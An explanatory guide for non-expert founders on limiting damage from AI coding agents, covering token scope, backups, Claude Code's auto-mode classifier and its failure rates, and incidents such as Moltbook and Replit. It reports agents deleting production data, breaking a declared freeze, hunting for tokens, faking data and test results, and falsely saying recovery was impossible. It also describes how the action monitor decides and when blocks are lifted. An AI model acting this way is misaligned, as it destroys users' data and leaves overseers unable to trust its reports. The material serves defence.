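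Larger teams usually rely on a colleague to guard access to production. When Grigorev was learning this work, a more experienced engineer gave him access only to staging and deployed the finished work to production for him. A founder working alone can get some of the same protection from a hosting service that deploys the code once she approves it, so the agent doesn't need a production token for ordinary releases. Changes to the live database still require some form of access, and that is the access to grant most reluctantly.

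Hosting companies could do much of this by default. Railway already lets customers create separate environments, and each project token works in only one of them. A hosting company could create staging and production environments when a project begins and give the agent only the staging token. The agent could then reach production only if the owner deliberately gave it access.

Choosing a token's scope is harder for a non-expert than it sounds. On Railway's screen, "No workspace" gives the token access to everything in the account, but someone who has never heard of workspaces could easily take it for the most limited choice. She should prefer a project token for one environment, and ask what a wider token would add before accepting it. She should be most careful when a command has just failed, because a broader token will often make the error go away.

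Even a narrow token can do serious harm inside its own environment, as the lack of a domain-only token shows, so production still needs a backup when the agent's token is narrow.

### Secrets in files, and read-only access

Coding agents read many files during a task and can use a token they find in any of them for any purpose. Crane's unused token was in an unrelated file, and the swimming teacher's is still in her settings file.

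She can reduce this risk without understanding her project's files. Hosting companies list active tokens on their websites, and she can delete any she does not recognise or no longer needs. On Railway, a deleted token stops working immediately. Deleting a token may break something, but she can then create a narrower token for that one job.

She can also connect the agent without leaving a permanent token on her computer. Railway's service at mcp.railway.com lets AI tools manage projects once the customer signs in through a browser. Crane warned others against it because he believed it relied on the same unlimited tokens. But Abdelwahab says the access is short-lived, nothing is stored on the disk, and the customer chooses which projects to share. If she cancels the connection, any outstanding access token expires within an hour.

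This is safer by default, but customers may not use it. In its instructions for agents, Railway recommends its command-line tool to an agent working on the user's own machine, and that tool saves the login there. Railway also tells agents to choose the narrowest token that does the job, but the previous section's experiments suggest that such advice is less reliable than a token that permits only what the job requires.

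For jobs that need no changes, an agent can be given read-only access, which prevents it from deleting anything. On the afternoon when nobody could book, the teacher's agent could have read the server's logs and found the cause without permission to alter anything. She would have granted more access only for the repair. Railway's browser sign-in for outside applications has three access levels: viewer, member and admin. The application requests a level and the customer picks the projects, so the teacher needs to notice when a tool that only reports on her site requests admin access.

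A vendor could reasonably start every agent at the lowest level of access and have it ask for more when a task requires it. But read-only access does not protect privacy, because an agent that can read the bookings can copy children's names and birthdays into a log or send them to another service.

### Delayed deletion

Delayed deletion requires the least from the operator of all these protections. The hosting company marks the data for removal, keeps it for a fixed period and emails her a link to restore it. She only has to notice the deletion in time, even if she didn't foresee the mistake or choose a setting. Railway keeps the data for 48 hours, so if it were deleted on a Friday afternoon, she would have until Sunday afternoon to find the email.

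The delay covers only some kinds of deletion. In *Production Data Loss*, muckenhammer-create (2026) told Railway in May 2026 that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. The reply explained that the 48-hour delay applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping it, a distinction few non-experts would think to ask about.

Commands inside the database are a larger gap. Early that month a children's science education business in Atlantic Canada lost its bookings, customer records and financial data when a database command deleted the structure that held them but left the volume intact. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, the account owner, docrocket-mad, cited Railway's article about PocketOS and asked for the same kind of recovery. The reply was that Railway could recover a deleted volume but could not undo a command that the database had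 carried out as instructed.

The poster does not describe their training or say whether an agent ran the command, but they were attempting a fairly advanced recovery from the database's own files. They also complained that the PocketOS article had made Railway seem to protect against more than it does.

Another customer, qavaeat, in *Data lost*, found every table empty after running a Prisma migration command meant for development. The shadow database caused the same kind of loss in a different way. This customer was on a cheaper plan without automatic backups, and their skill level is unknown. An agent that writes migrations can issue commands like these in its ordinary work, so a founder who relies only on delayed deletion has no protection against mistakes the agent is quite likely to make.

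### Backups out of the agent's reach

How much a firm loses depends on the age of its newest surviving backup. Suppose a firm takes 40 bookings a day, spread evenly over ten hours, and staff need ten minutes to reconstruct each lost booking from payment records and emails. Three months is about 90 days.

| Newest surviving backup | Most bookings lost | Time to reconstruct them |
|---|---|---|
| Three months old | 3,600 | 600 hours |
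| Nightly | 40 | 6 hours 40 minutes |
| Hourly | 4 | 40 minutes |

If the deletion comes at a random moment in the working day, the average loss is about half the maximum, or about 20 bookings with nightly backups and 2 with hourly ones. Going from a three-month-old copy to a nightly one saves 3,560 bookings, and going from nightly to hourly saves at most another 36. A small firm should therefore get one nightly copy somewhere safe before considering more frequent backups.

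Frequent backups are useless if they are deleted along with the original data. A firm that has taken bookings at this rate for three years, and keeps its hourly backups only on the same volume as its data, would lose all 43,800 bookings if that volume were deleted. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* observes that PocketOS survived because Railway had kept a copy the agent could not reach.

Railway customers have to switch on scheduled backups for each database. The daily, weekly and monthly options are simple enough for anyone to choose, but Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* warns that these backups are lost if the volume is lost. If somebody deletes the volume or the project, only an export stored elsewhere is left.

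Setting up that export takes technical work. Following Railway's guide, the customer creates a storage bucket and a small scheduled service, supplies a script, fills in six settings and chooses what hour the script runs. Storage costs 1.5 cents per gigabyte a month, so thirty nightly copies of a one-gigabyte database would cost about 45 cents. The customer who started the *best practices* thread still thought it excessive to set up and monitor a second provider to back up the first, and wondered about keeping the copies in a bucket inside the same project. A Railway employee replied that this was convenient but would not be a real backup if something took down the whole project.

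The teacher could ask her agent to build the export, and it would probably manage. But the scheduled service needs a key to the bucket, and if she follows Railway's guide, that key will be in the service's settings. An agent with wide access to the project might read the key and use it to delete the backups as well as deleting the database. She needs to ask for storage in a separate account whose password the agent never sees, and for a key that can add files but not delete them.

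Grigorev also turned on versioning for his own copies, which keeps earlier versions of a file when someone deletes or overwrites it, and he schedules regular tests to check that a copy can be restored. A hosting company could include all of this in every paid database and keep the copies in an account that no customer token can open. Until one does, a founder choosing a host can ask its support staff which copy of the data would be left if an agent deleted everything it could reach, and how to get that copy back.

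## Approving the agent's actions

Some jobs, such as adding the waiting list, require the swimming teacher's agent to change the live database, however narrowly she limits its access. Her coding tool then shows her a permission prompt.

To decide well whether to approve the agent's command, the operator would have to know what it does, which system it will run on, and whether the job calls for it. She can't read the command, so she relies on other signs. The agent has been right so far, the waiting list obviously needs something in the database, and refusing would leave the feature half built. But she would see the same signs if the command also deleted the payment records.

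An operator's approval works as a check only if she is more likely to refuse a dangerous command than a safe one. If she would approve both, the prompt doesn't change what runs, but it does shift responsibility to her. Claude Code does this explicitly in the mode that turns prompts off. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the first time someone starts that mode, a dialog asks them to accept responsibility for what the agent does without permission checks. Ordinary prompts shift responsibility less openly. A founder who clicked "yes" to the command that emptied her database can hardly complain that the agent acted without permission, whatever the click means legally.

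### Why people stop reading prompts

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026), published in March, reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A high approval rate proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But many users were also trying to get rid of the prompts. Sixty-two percent had either used the mode without prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

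Security researchers studied the same problem in browser warnings long before coding agents existed. People who repeatedly see a warning without coming to harm stop reading it, which researchers call habituation. It may set in quickly with coding agents. *Claude code 新手篇 8.5* (timwei, 2026), a Chinese-language tutorial for beginners, quotes Anthropic's guide to good practice: "After the tenth approval you're clicking through rather than reviewing."

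### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command

The August announcement includes an experiment that measured attention directly. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through an outside research company for a coding study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so no dangerous command ran.

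The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automatic action check, a separate model that allows or blocks each of the agent's actions in place of a permission prompt. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and it blocked 937 of the commands, or 89%. The announcement adds that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, and that testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The rest follows by subtraction:

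| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

A person and the check together would have caught 943 of the 1,053 commands, six more than the check alone. The testers refused only 5% of the 116 commands that the check let through, well below the rate at which they refused commands overall.

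They also got worse as the prompts accumulated, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A person who saw only a few prompts a week might do better than either figure, but the experiment did not test that.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no customers to lose. A founder might read more carefully when her own bookings are at stake, although the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should also have made them careful. Anthropic did not split the results by skill, so we can't tell from them how a non-expert would do. Someone who cannot read the commands probably would not do better than 13.6% unless she became nervous and refused more of everything. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include the number of safe commands the testers refused in the same sessions, or the number the check would have blocked.

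Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The sessions came from accounts that allowed this use of their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and in 2.4% of those in auto mode.

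This comparison is weaker than the experiment because nobody assigned the sessions at random. Auto mode was still optional then, and the people who chose it may have been more skilled or done safer work. Some commands in the manual sessions may also have run without a prompt. Almost half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that automatically approved some shell commands, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions and would presumably be much lower across all sessions.

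### How supervision changes with experience

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of Claude Code use, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's stop. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that this still leaves more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

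Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, while experienced ones let the agent work, watch it and intervene when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and a law requiring approval of every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Experience here means the number of sessions a person has completed, not their skill. Anthropic rated skill separately in its later study of 400,000 sessions, where novices did worst. The swimming teacher could complete 750 sessions and still be unable to read a migration. People who reached 750 sessions were also unusual. The data covered only users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 by then had averaged about five sessions a day. Many of them were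 probably professional developers, and people who gave up on the tool early had dropped out of the comparison.

She could copy part of the experienced users' strategy in an afternoon by turning off the prompts, but she would find it harder to interrupt the agent as they do. The most common reason for interrupting (32%) was to supply missing technical context or corrections, which she often can't do. She can notice when an agent is slow, stuck or doing too much, which was the next most common reason (17%). According to a footnote in the study, the shift from approving to watching may be slower, or take another form, where checking the work needs the same expertise as doing it. The same footnote gives software as an easier case because people can test it before release. Running a production system is one of the harder cases for a founder who can test a button but not a backup.

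### How auto mode decides

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans have started in auto mode unless the user had chosen otherwise. Newer versions start in auto mode for all interactive sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. So a non-expert who never opens the settings now gets the automatic check instead of the prompts she would have had a year ago.

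Auto mode first applies any rules the user has set. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the project folder without further checks, and sends nearly everything else to a second model. According to Anthropic, that model works in two stages. The first quickly classifies the action as "allow" or "block", and leans towards blocking. If the result is "block", a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision.

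The model receives the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of standing instructions. It does not receive the agent's explanations, because they could persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't receive the commands' output, because a web page or file could contain instructions planted by an attacker.

By default, the check blocks a long list of actions, including production deployments, migrations on production systems and `terraform destroy`, the command that deleted Alexey Grigorev's course platform. It is also meant to stop an agent from searching files for another token after a login error. The agent at PocketOS did roughly that, although it ran in Cursor. Inside Anthropic, for example, the check blocked an agent that tried to use a role with full control of the account when someone had asked for read-only access to billing.

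The user can override most of these blocks by asking for the exact action. In an example from Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, "clean up the repo" does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history, but a specific request to overwrite it does. By the same logic, "add a waiting list" should not authorise a migration on the live database, but "run the waiting-list migration on swim-live" should. If Grigorev had asked for `terraform destroy` by name, the check would probably have allowed it.

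Anthropic tested an early version of the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted something the user said as consent. It rarely interrupted safe work, blocking 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff.

When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the permission prompts come back. In most sessions, the agent receives only the message "Blocked by classifier". The user may see a short label such as "Production Deploy", and can open a list of recently blocked actions and approve a retry.

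The hardest decisions still go to the human, often with little explanation. When timwei asked the agent to upload an article, auto mode stopped it from searching his stored passwords. The agent then gave him two commands to run himself, which worked. timwei describes himself as an engineer who builds with AI. A non-expert would probably have pasted in the commands without knowing what they did, and auto mode does not check commands that users run in their own terminals.

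Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep going without asking clarifying questions unless the user's instructions call for them, so her standing instruction to ask whenever more than one thing fits her description becomes more important. It also lets the agent send new code to the project's main branch, the shared copy of the code that counts as current. Some founders have set their hosting service to publish whatever arrives there, so sending code to that branch also deploys it.

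### Harmless-looking commands on the wrong target

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks on ordinary commands that might act on the wrong target, unlike the obviously dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. They ran Claude Code, Codex and the Chinese tool Qwen Code on 128 operating tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and clearing out old files. An answer key defined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

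When the agents went outside that limit, the checks usually approved the actions. Claude Code's check approved 13 of 24 such actions (54%), Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%) and Codex's 78 of 84 (93%). The checks also blocked a good deal of legitimate work. Claude Code's check stopped 46% of the forbidden actions and 37% of the permitted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a sample this small. Its decisions were also inconsistent, with 13, 10 and 16 wrong approvals in three rounds of checking the same 24 forbidden actions.

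The main problem was missing information. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action was neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The swimming teacher's request to "delete the old test bookings" leaves out the same kind of information. A check given only that request and a command that deletes everything with "test" in its name would have no basis for blocking the command.

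The researchers then added a sentence to each request to specify which environment, owner and part of the software the job covered, and submitted the same actions again.

| Automatic check | Forbidden actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

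A more powerful model did not have this effect. In Codex and Qwen Code, it approved slightly more of the forbidden actions than the standard model did. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the extra sentence, none of them attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs. Claude Code finished 94% of tasks correctly, up from 25%.

Some of Codex's remaining errors had a different cause. Its check rates how well the user has authorised an action and how risky the action is. In one round, it rated 30 forbidden actions as poorly authorised but only moderately risky, and approved 16 of them, usually because it judged the effect to be small or reversible. Deleting twenty database rows looks small in that sense, even if each row is a child's place in a badge test.

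These failure rates are higher than an operator should expect in everyday work, because the benchmark's designers deliberately made the requests ambiguous. The improvement may also be overstated. Yang and colleagues took the extra sentences from the answer key, so the sentences were complete and correct. They didn't test the partial or mistaken limits that a busy founder might write. Still, an instruction to touch only Demo Pool's bookings guides the agent and also gives the check a rule for what to block. She should put it in her own message or in the standing instructions, because the check doesn't read the agent's replies. Permanent limits are safer in the standing instructions, since the tool may shorten a long conversation and lose her message.

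### Advice that a non-expert cannot follow

Anthropic ends its case for auto mode by making an exception for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, where "we still recommend reviewing Claude's actions yourself." Its engineers had written in March that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, because it replaces their own judgement with a check that sometimes fails.

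The swimming teacher has no such judgement to give up, so auto mode is a clearer improvement for her than for an expert. But the advice assumes that a competent person will review the most dangerous changes. If she switches back to prompts to follow it and approves a migration she can't read, she replaces a check that caught 89% of dangerous commands with her own review, which is unlikely to match the testers' 13.6%. She would do better to leave auto mode on and add another form of review.

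She also has to recognise high-stakes changes, and the list of blocked actions helps. When auto mode stops a production migration, she knows that it is the kind of step Anthropic wants a person to examine. She should get help or try the change in staging first, but the natural reaction is to type "yes, go ahead and run it", which may be specific enough to lift the block. If the block appears with every routine release, she will probably get used to it, as she did to the prompts.

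A recent backup that the agent can't reach makes the review less critical, but it doesn't help if a change exposes customers' records to strangers. The operator therefore still needs a person or a tool to check the change itself.

### A plan in plain language

Claude Code and similar tools can write a plan before they change anything, and the user can approve it, edit it or send it back. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users evidently read the plans, but they don't necessarily catch dangers in them. Sending a plan back is also the normal way to ask for a different design, so many of the rejections may have been about minor details such as a button's colour.

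A plan is useful to a non-expert because she can ask for it in terms of her business. The teacher could ask which records the waiting list will change, whether any school will notice, what she could not reverse, and what she should see on her screen if it worked. If the answer mentions payments, she can ask why a waiting list involves them.

But the agent writes the plan, so the plan can include only what the agent has thought of. The agent that emptied the Supabase database in July would presumably have described the step that did it as a harmless comparison. Approving a plan in Claude Code also starts the work, and one of the approval options switches to auto mode. An operator who chooses that option has approved only the plan, and the automatic check alone screens the commands that carry it out.

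Even experts tend to accept an agent's view of a problem. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked through a statistical problem with an AI coding agent. At four points the analysts had to choose between two defensible methods, and a coin flip decided which one the agent favoured. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Afterwards 77% repeated the agent's arguments when they justified their choices, and only 15% mentioned the agent.

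Neither option in that trial was wrong, so the trial doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted a harmful one. It does suggest that a founder should not expect to find a plan's flaws by reading the agent's argument for it. She will do better by asking questions she can answer from her own knowledge, such as whether the plan affects a school unrelated to the request.

### A second model

She can also ask a different AI model what the command could delete or expose. Auto mode is also a second model, but it usually gives no explanation, while a chat model will explain a migration in plain language and answer as many follow-up questions as she has. A model from another company may also have different blind spots.

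How well a model reviews an agent's actions depends heavily on what the operator tells it. Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same recorded actions to review, using the same procedure. When the models saw only the request and the commands, they approved 58% of the forbidden actions. Adding the output of earlier commands and details such as each item's owner did not help (59%). Stating the limits of the job without these extra facts reduced the rate to 9%, and providing both reduced it to 1%.

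The teacher should give the second model her original request, the limits of the job and the command itself. She should also include what she can find out about the command's target, ideally from the hosting company's website, such as the fact that the address belongs to the database her customers use. She should leave out the agent's own explanation, because Anthropic found that its check did worse on agents that overstep when the check could read their messages and the output of their commands.

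This takes a few minutes, which is reasonable before a migration but not before every command. The second model also has access only to what she pastes in. It can identify that a command wipes whatever database is set as its shadow database, but not which database that is unless she includes the address.

### An engineer paid by the hour

Hiring an engineer comes closest to what Anthropic recommends. An engineer can log in to the hosting account, see which database the token gives access to, and test the migration on a copy, without relying on the agent's description. They may also notice a danger that a non-expert operator wouldn't know to ask about.

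But an engineer can't watch the agent all day, and anyone who has to approve hundreds of actions in a row is likely to tire, as the testers did. The analysts in the trial were also professionals, and the agent still determined most of their choices. The teacher should therefore ask the engineer to look at the system and form an opinion before reading the agent's summary, and request these reviews only for changes that could destroy or expose customers' data.

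The engineer's first paid hour is probably better spent on rules that stay in place. Claude Code lets a user forbid certain commands outright, or require a prompt for them even in auto mode. These rules are easy to get subtly wrong. Anthropic warns that a rule written for the usual form of the upload command misses the same command with an extra option in the middle, which an engineer would know to test for. The engineer could also describe which systems are live, since auto mode can read descriptions in ordinary language. By default, auto mode treats a server as sensitive if "prod" or "production" appears in its name, so a database called swim-live might not get that protection.

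Engineers are also not always available. If nobody can book at 3:50 p.m., the teacher will not wait until the next morning for a review. She and the engineer can decide beforehand what the agent may do alone in an emergency. They could let it restart the server or go back to yesterday's version, but require it to wait for the engineer before deleting or altering customers' records, even if the site stays down for the evening.

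## Noticing damage and recovering from it

The outage at 3:50 p.m. was easy to notice because a school phoned about it. Damage that the operator notices at once, such as an empty database or a page that won't load, is a loud failure. If the waiting-list migration had instead let strangers read every family's details, parents would have kept booking, the schools would have kept printing registers, and nobody would have phoned. Damage like this, where the application still seems to work, is a silent failure.

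### What a working screen can't show

When a parent opens "My bookings", the application fetches that parent's bookings from the database and displays them. The page would look the same even if the database would give everyone's bookings to a stranger who requested them, or if last night's backup had stopped halfway. Lost records may also go unnoticed. If a migration deleted every payment from 2024, the page listing this month's payments would still be correct, and the teacher might discover the loss only when a school asked for figures for its accounts.

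Vibe coders judge software by running it, which catches obvious failures but misses most of those with no visible symptoms. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a video-making prototype that a non-technical marketing colleague at the consultancy Thoughtworks had built with AI tools. When the firm's AI engineers came to expand it, the AI recommended making its file storage public. When they challenged this, the AI replied that every company does it, and it offered a secure alternative only after they firmly refused. It also proposed a role that could create tokens for databases the job didn't involve. Neither problem would have stopped the videos from playing, but the engineers caught both because they knew what to ask.

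### The Moltbook database

Moltbook is a social network on which AI agents post and chat. Its creator, whom SecurityBrief Asia names as Matt Schlicht, wrote that he "didn't write a single line of code" for it and had supplied a vision for the technical architecture. He did not say in that statement how much of the result he was able to check.

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, which lets code in a visitor's browser send requests straight to the database. Each request carries a key that anyone can find in the page's code. The key is meant to be public and does little more than identify the project. Row-level security protects the data through rules in the database on who may read or change which rows. In the swimming teacher's bookings table, each row is one booking, and a rule might let a signed-in parent read only the rows with their own family number. The database applies the rule to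 every request that carries the public key, including those a stranger types by hand. If nobody has set up any rules, the public key gives access to every row.

Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers at the cloud security company browsed the site as ordinary visitors on 31 January 2026 and found the public key within minutes. They then queried the database for a few rows from its table of agents. It returned the secret tokens of some of the site's best-known agents, which would have let the researchers post as them. Working access rules would have produced an empty list or an error.

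About 4.75 million records were exposed this way, including 1.5 million such tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations. Some of the conversations contained passwords for other companies' services. The researchers could also change records, which they confirmed by editing a live post.

The repair took several rounds. Wiz contacted Moltbook at 21:48 UTC, and by 23:29 Moltbook had closed three tables. It closed four more at 00:13. At 00:31 Wiz found that anyone could still alter posts, and Moltbook blocked that 13 minutes later. At 00:50 Wiz found three more open tables, one of which held 29,631 of the email addresses. Moltbook closed the last of them at 01:00, a little over three hours after the first message.

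A founder working alone with an agent could easily have stopped at 23:29. The site worked, the tables named in the first report were closed, and the agent would probably have said that it had fixed the problem. Moltbook fixed more because people outside the company kept testing. Another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had independently found the same hole, so attackers could have found it too.

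### How common exposed databases are

The closest 2026 measurement for an application like the swimming teacher's comes from Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* The company scanned live sites that used Supabase and were built with Lovable, v0 or one of three other AI tools. It found at least one critical flaw on 173 of the 1,072 sites (16%). The 98% in the title is less alarming than it sounds, because about half of the 6,185 flaws were low-severity or informational.

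The 16% may include sites whose critical flaw was something other than an open database. Symbiotic sells security products, and it found the sites through search queries, which don't produce a random sample. However, an outside scan can miss flaws that appear only after a customer logs in.

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* examined the code itself and found that broken access control, a failure to enforce who may see or do what, was the most common type of flaw, affecting 64% of the applications. Small applications had fewer flaws in total than very large ones but almost four times as many per thousand lines of code (0.85 against 0.22), so a founder shouldn't assume that her booking tool is safe because it is small.

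Red Access's figures, which cover everything it found on four platforms, are far lower. Axios' report implies 1.3%, and later accounts imply even less. *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that roughly 5,000 of the 380,000 assets looked corporate and just over 2,000 of those held sensitive data. PPC Land's summary of WIRED's report similarly says that close to 2,000 applications exposed private data, out of more than 5,000 with essentially no login or other protection. About 0.5% of the assets is therefore the safer figure.

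The samples differ, which probably explains some of the gap between 0.5% and 16%. Many of the 380,000 assets were presumably pages that held nothing private, while every site in Symbiotic's scan had a database behind it. The 16% figure is therefore more relevant to a founder who keeps customers' records in Supabase.

### Who checks, and who only worries

Most people who vibe code know that the code may have hidden faults. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026), in *From Prompting to Verification*, surveyed 54 non-developers, 54 novices and 54 professional developers, all of whom did some vibe coding. The groups held similar views of the code's quality and did not differ significantly on whether AI-generated code "looks correct but hides deeper problems".

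About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the AI's code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. Non-developers also agreed more than the other groups that they sometimes gave up on a bug because they couldn't understand the AI's code. When an error appeared, they were more likely than professionals to ask the AI again instead of looking for the cause.

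Fawzy and his co-authors call this a "possible" "perception–action gap" because they asked people about their habits and didn't watch them work. Some of the answers are hard to reconcile. All three groups typically agreed that they tested or reviewed the code carefully, but professionals may well have meant that they read the code, and non-developers that they clicked through the software.

Being a non-developer also explained less than it first seemed to. The differences between the groups were no longer significant after controlling for how long people had used AI tools and how many hours they spent coding. People who spent more time coding without vibe coding checked more often, but this finding is of little use to the swimming teacher, who, like 46% of the non-developers, never codes without vibe coding.

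Respondents also said what would make AI-generated code safer to use or trust. The most common answers concerned reliability, such as warnings about errors, while safety and privacy came up least. People asked for help with the failures they had noticed, and few would have noticed an exposed database, because it doesn't produce an error message. The survey covers code before use, mostly in hobby and personal projects, and provides no direct evidence of how people watch a live system. Only 17% of the non-developers used vibe coding for production work.

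### When users notice damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 207 of them, somebody had suffered harm or demonstrated a working attack. The paper records how each of these problems was discovered, except where the report left this out.

Users noticed the damage immediately in 83% of cases and later in 10%. In the remaining 8%, they never noticed, and security researchers made the cases public. Those cases typically involved an agent leaking passwords or keys to an attacker.

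These figures probably greatly overstate the share of failures that are loud, because most of the reports came from users describing their own losses, and users can't report a loss they haven't noticed. If loud and silent failures were equally common, but users reported one in 100 loud failures and only one in 1,000 silent ones, loud failures would make up 91% of the reports.

The agents usually failed to report the damage. In 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% they recognised the harm and apologised, and in 11% they gave a false account of it, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. One agent announced "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. Deleting code can also look like a successful repair, because the error messages the code was causing disappear too.

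Late discovery matters because much of the damage was permanent. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were at least partly unrecoverable, and another 29% took the user considerable effort to fix. The study covers files rather than hosted databases, and the reports don't show how often agents cause damage. They do show that operators can't rely on the agent to mention a problem.

### Replit's agent and the rollback that worked

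Operators can have problems when an agent is their main source of information, as Jason Lemkin did with Replit's agent in July 2025. The agent deleted his database even though he had declared a freeze on changes, and what it told him before and after the deletion caused further problems.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the user's posts from day to day. He built a prototype within hours and by 17 July was calling Replit the most addictive application he had ever used. On 18 July he wrote that the agent had spent the day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check of one small piece of code. He later said it had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Invented records look much like real ones on a screen, so the agent had in effect hidden failures that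 would otherwise have been obvious.

Then he found that the database was gone. According to Fortune, it had held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. The agent told him that Replit's rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore it and that every version had been destroyed. On 19 July he reported that he had tried the rollback and it had worked. He declared another freeze the next day, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

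Reports disagree about Lemkin's skill. Fortune first calls him a software engineer and then a tech entrepreneur, while The Register introduces him as the founder of a business community. The Stack doubts that "production" is the right word for what it considers a quickly built pet project. It also blames him for not reading Replit's quick-start guide, which said that a rollback reversed database changes as well as code.

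That criticism is fair for an experienced user, but the guide could confuse a newcomer. It described a rollback as affecting the "entire development environment", and a newcomer who had just lost a production database could reasonably wonder whether that included the database. Many would ask the agent, which had already given the wrong answer.

The false answer could have done more harm than the deletion. An operator who believes that nothing can be recovered stops looking for a backup and starts rebuilding, which may destroy whatever was left to recover. Lemkin told Fortune that in hindsight he would have challenged the agent's report. But asking the agent again only produces another statement from the same source. He learned that the report was false by trying the rollback.

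Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced several changes. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, started work on staging environments, improved its rollback system and promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything. Separate databases should prevent this particular accident. But for an operator who can't judge the agent's claims, the most useful feature may be the one-click restore of the whole project, which Masad said already existed. If she knows where to find it, she needs no technical knowledge to test the agent's claim that recovery is impossible.

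### What an agent's report can leave out

Agents can accurately report damage they have caused. The agent that emptied the Supabase database in July 2026 told its user within minutes that it had done so. But accurate and false reports read much alike, so a non-expert has trouble telling them apart.

A report can also mislead the swimming teacher without containing any false statements. Suppose she asks for a nightly backup of everything, but the agent can't open the folder of signed medical forms. It backs up the rest and reports that the nightly backup is running. She wouldn't find out that the forms were missing from the backup until she needed to restore them.

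She can add an instruction to the agent's standing file telling it to finish every job by listing what it could not do, what it expected to find and didn't, and which steps it skipped. The list may still be incomplete, because the agent writes it.

A more dependable design would record what the agent did without relying on the agent's description. Zhong and colleagues built such a system for files. It shows the effects of each command, keeps earlier states so the agent can undo mistakes, and holds back all changes until the user accepts them. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agents noticed the damage and reversed it. In the other three, the agents treated the changes as part of the job, but the system still held them for the user to review. Apparently, the same agents that miss damage in ordinary use can catch much of it when they are shown what their commands changed.

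The system runs on Linux and protects files on the user's machine, so it wouldn't have saved a database at a hosting company. A hosting company could apply the same idea by holding back large changes and describing them in numbers. The teacher can't judge a database command, but "this will delete 900 bookings" would stop her immediately.

### Checks that do not depend on the agent

Until hosting companies do this, the teacher needs evidence from a source other than the agent. She can gather some of it herself without knowing how to code.

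| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a backup to a separate copy and count the records | A missing, partial or outdated backup | Records lost before the backup ran |
| Log in as a second customer and try to open the first one's records | Pages that show one family's data to another | Direct requests to the database, as at Moltbook |
| Have an outside service test the site every few minutes | Outages | Damage that leaves the tested page working |
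| Compare a day's bookings with the payment company's list | Missing or duplicated bookings | Exposed data |

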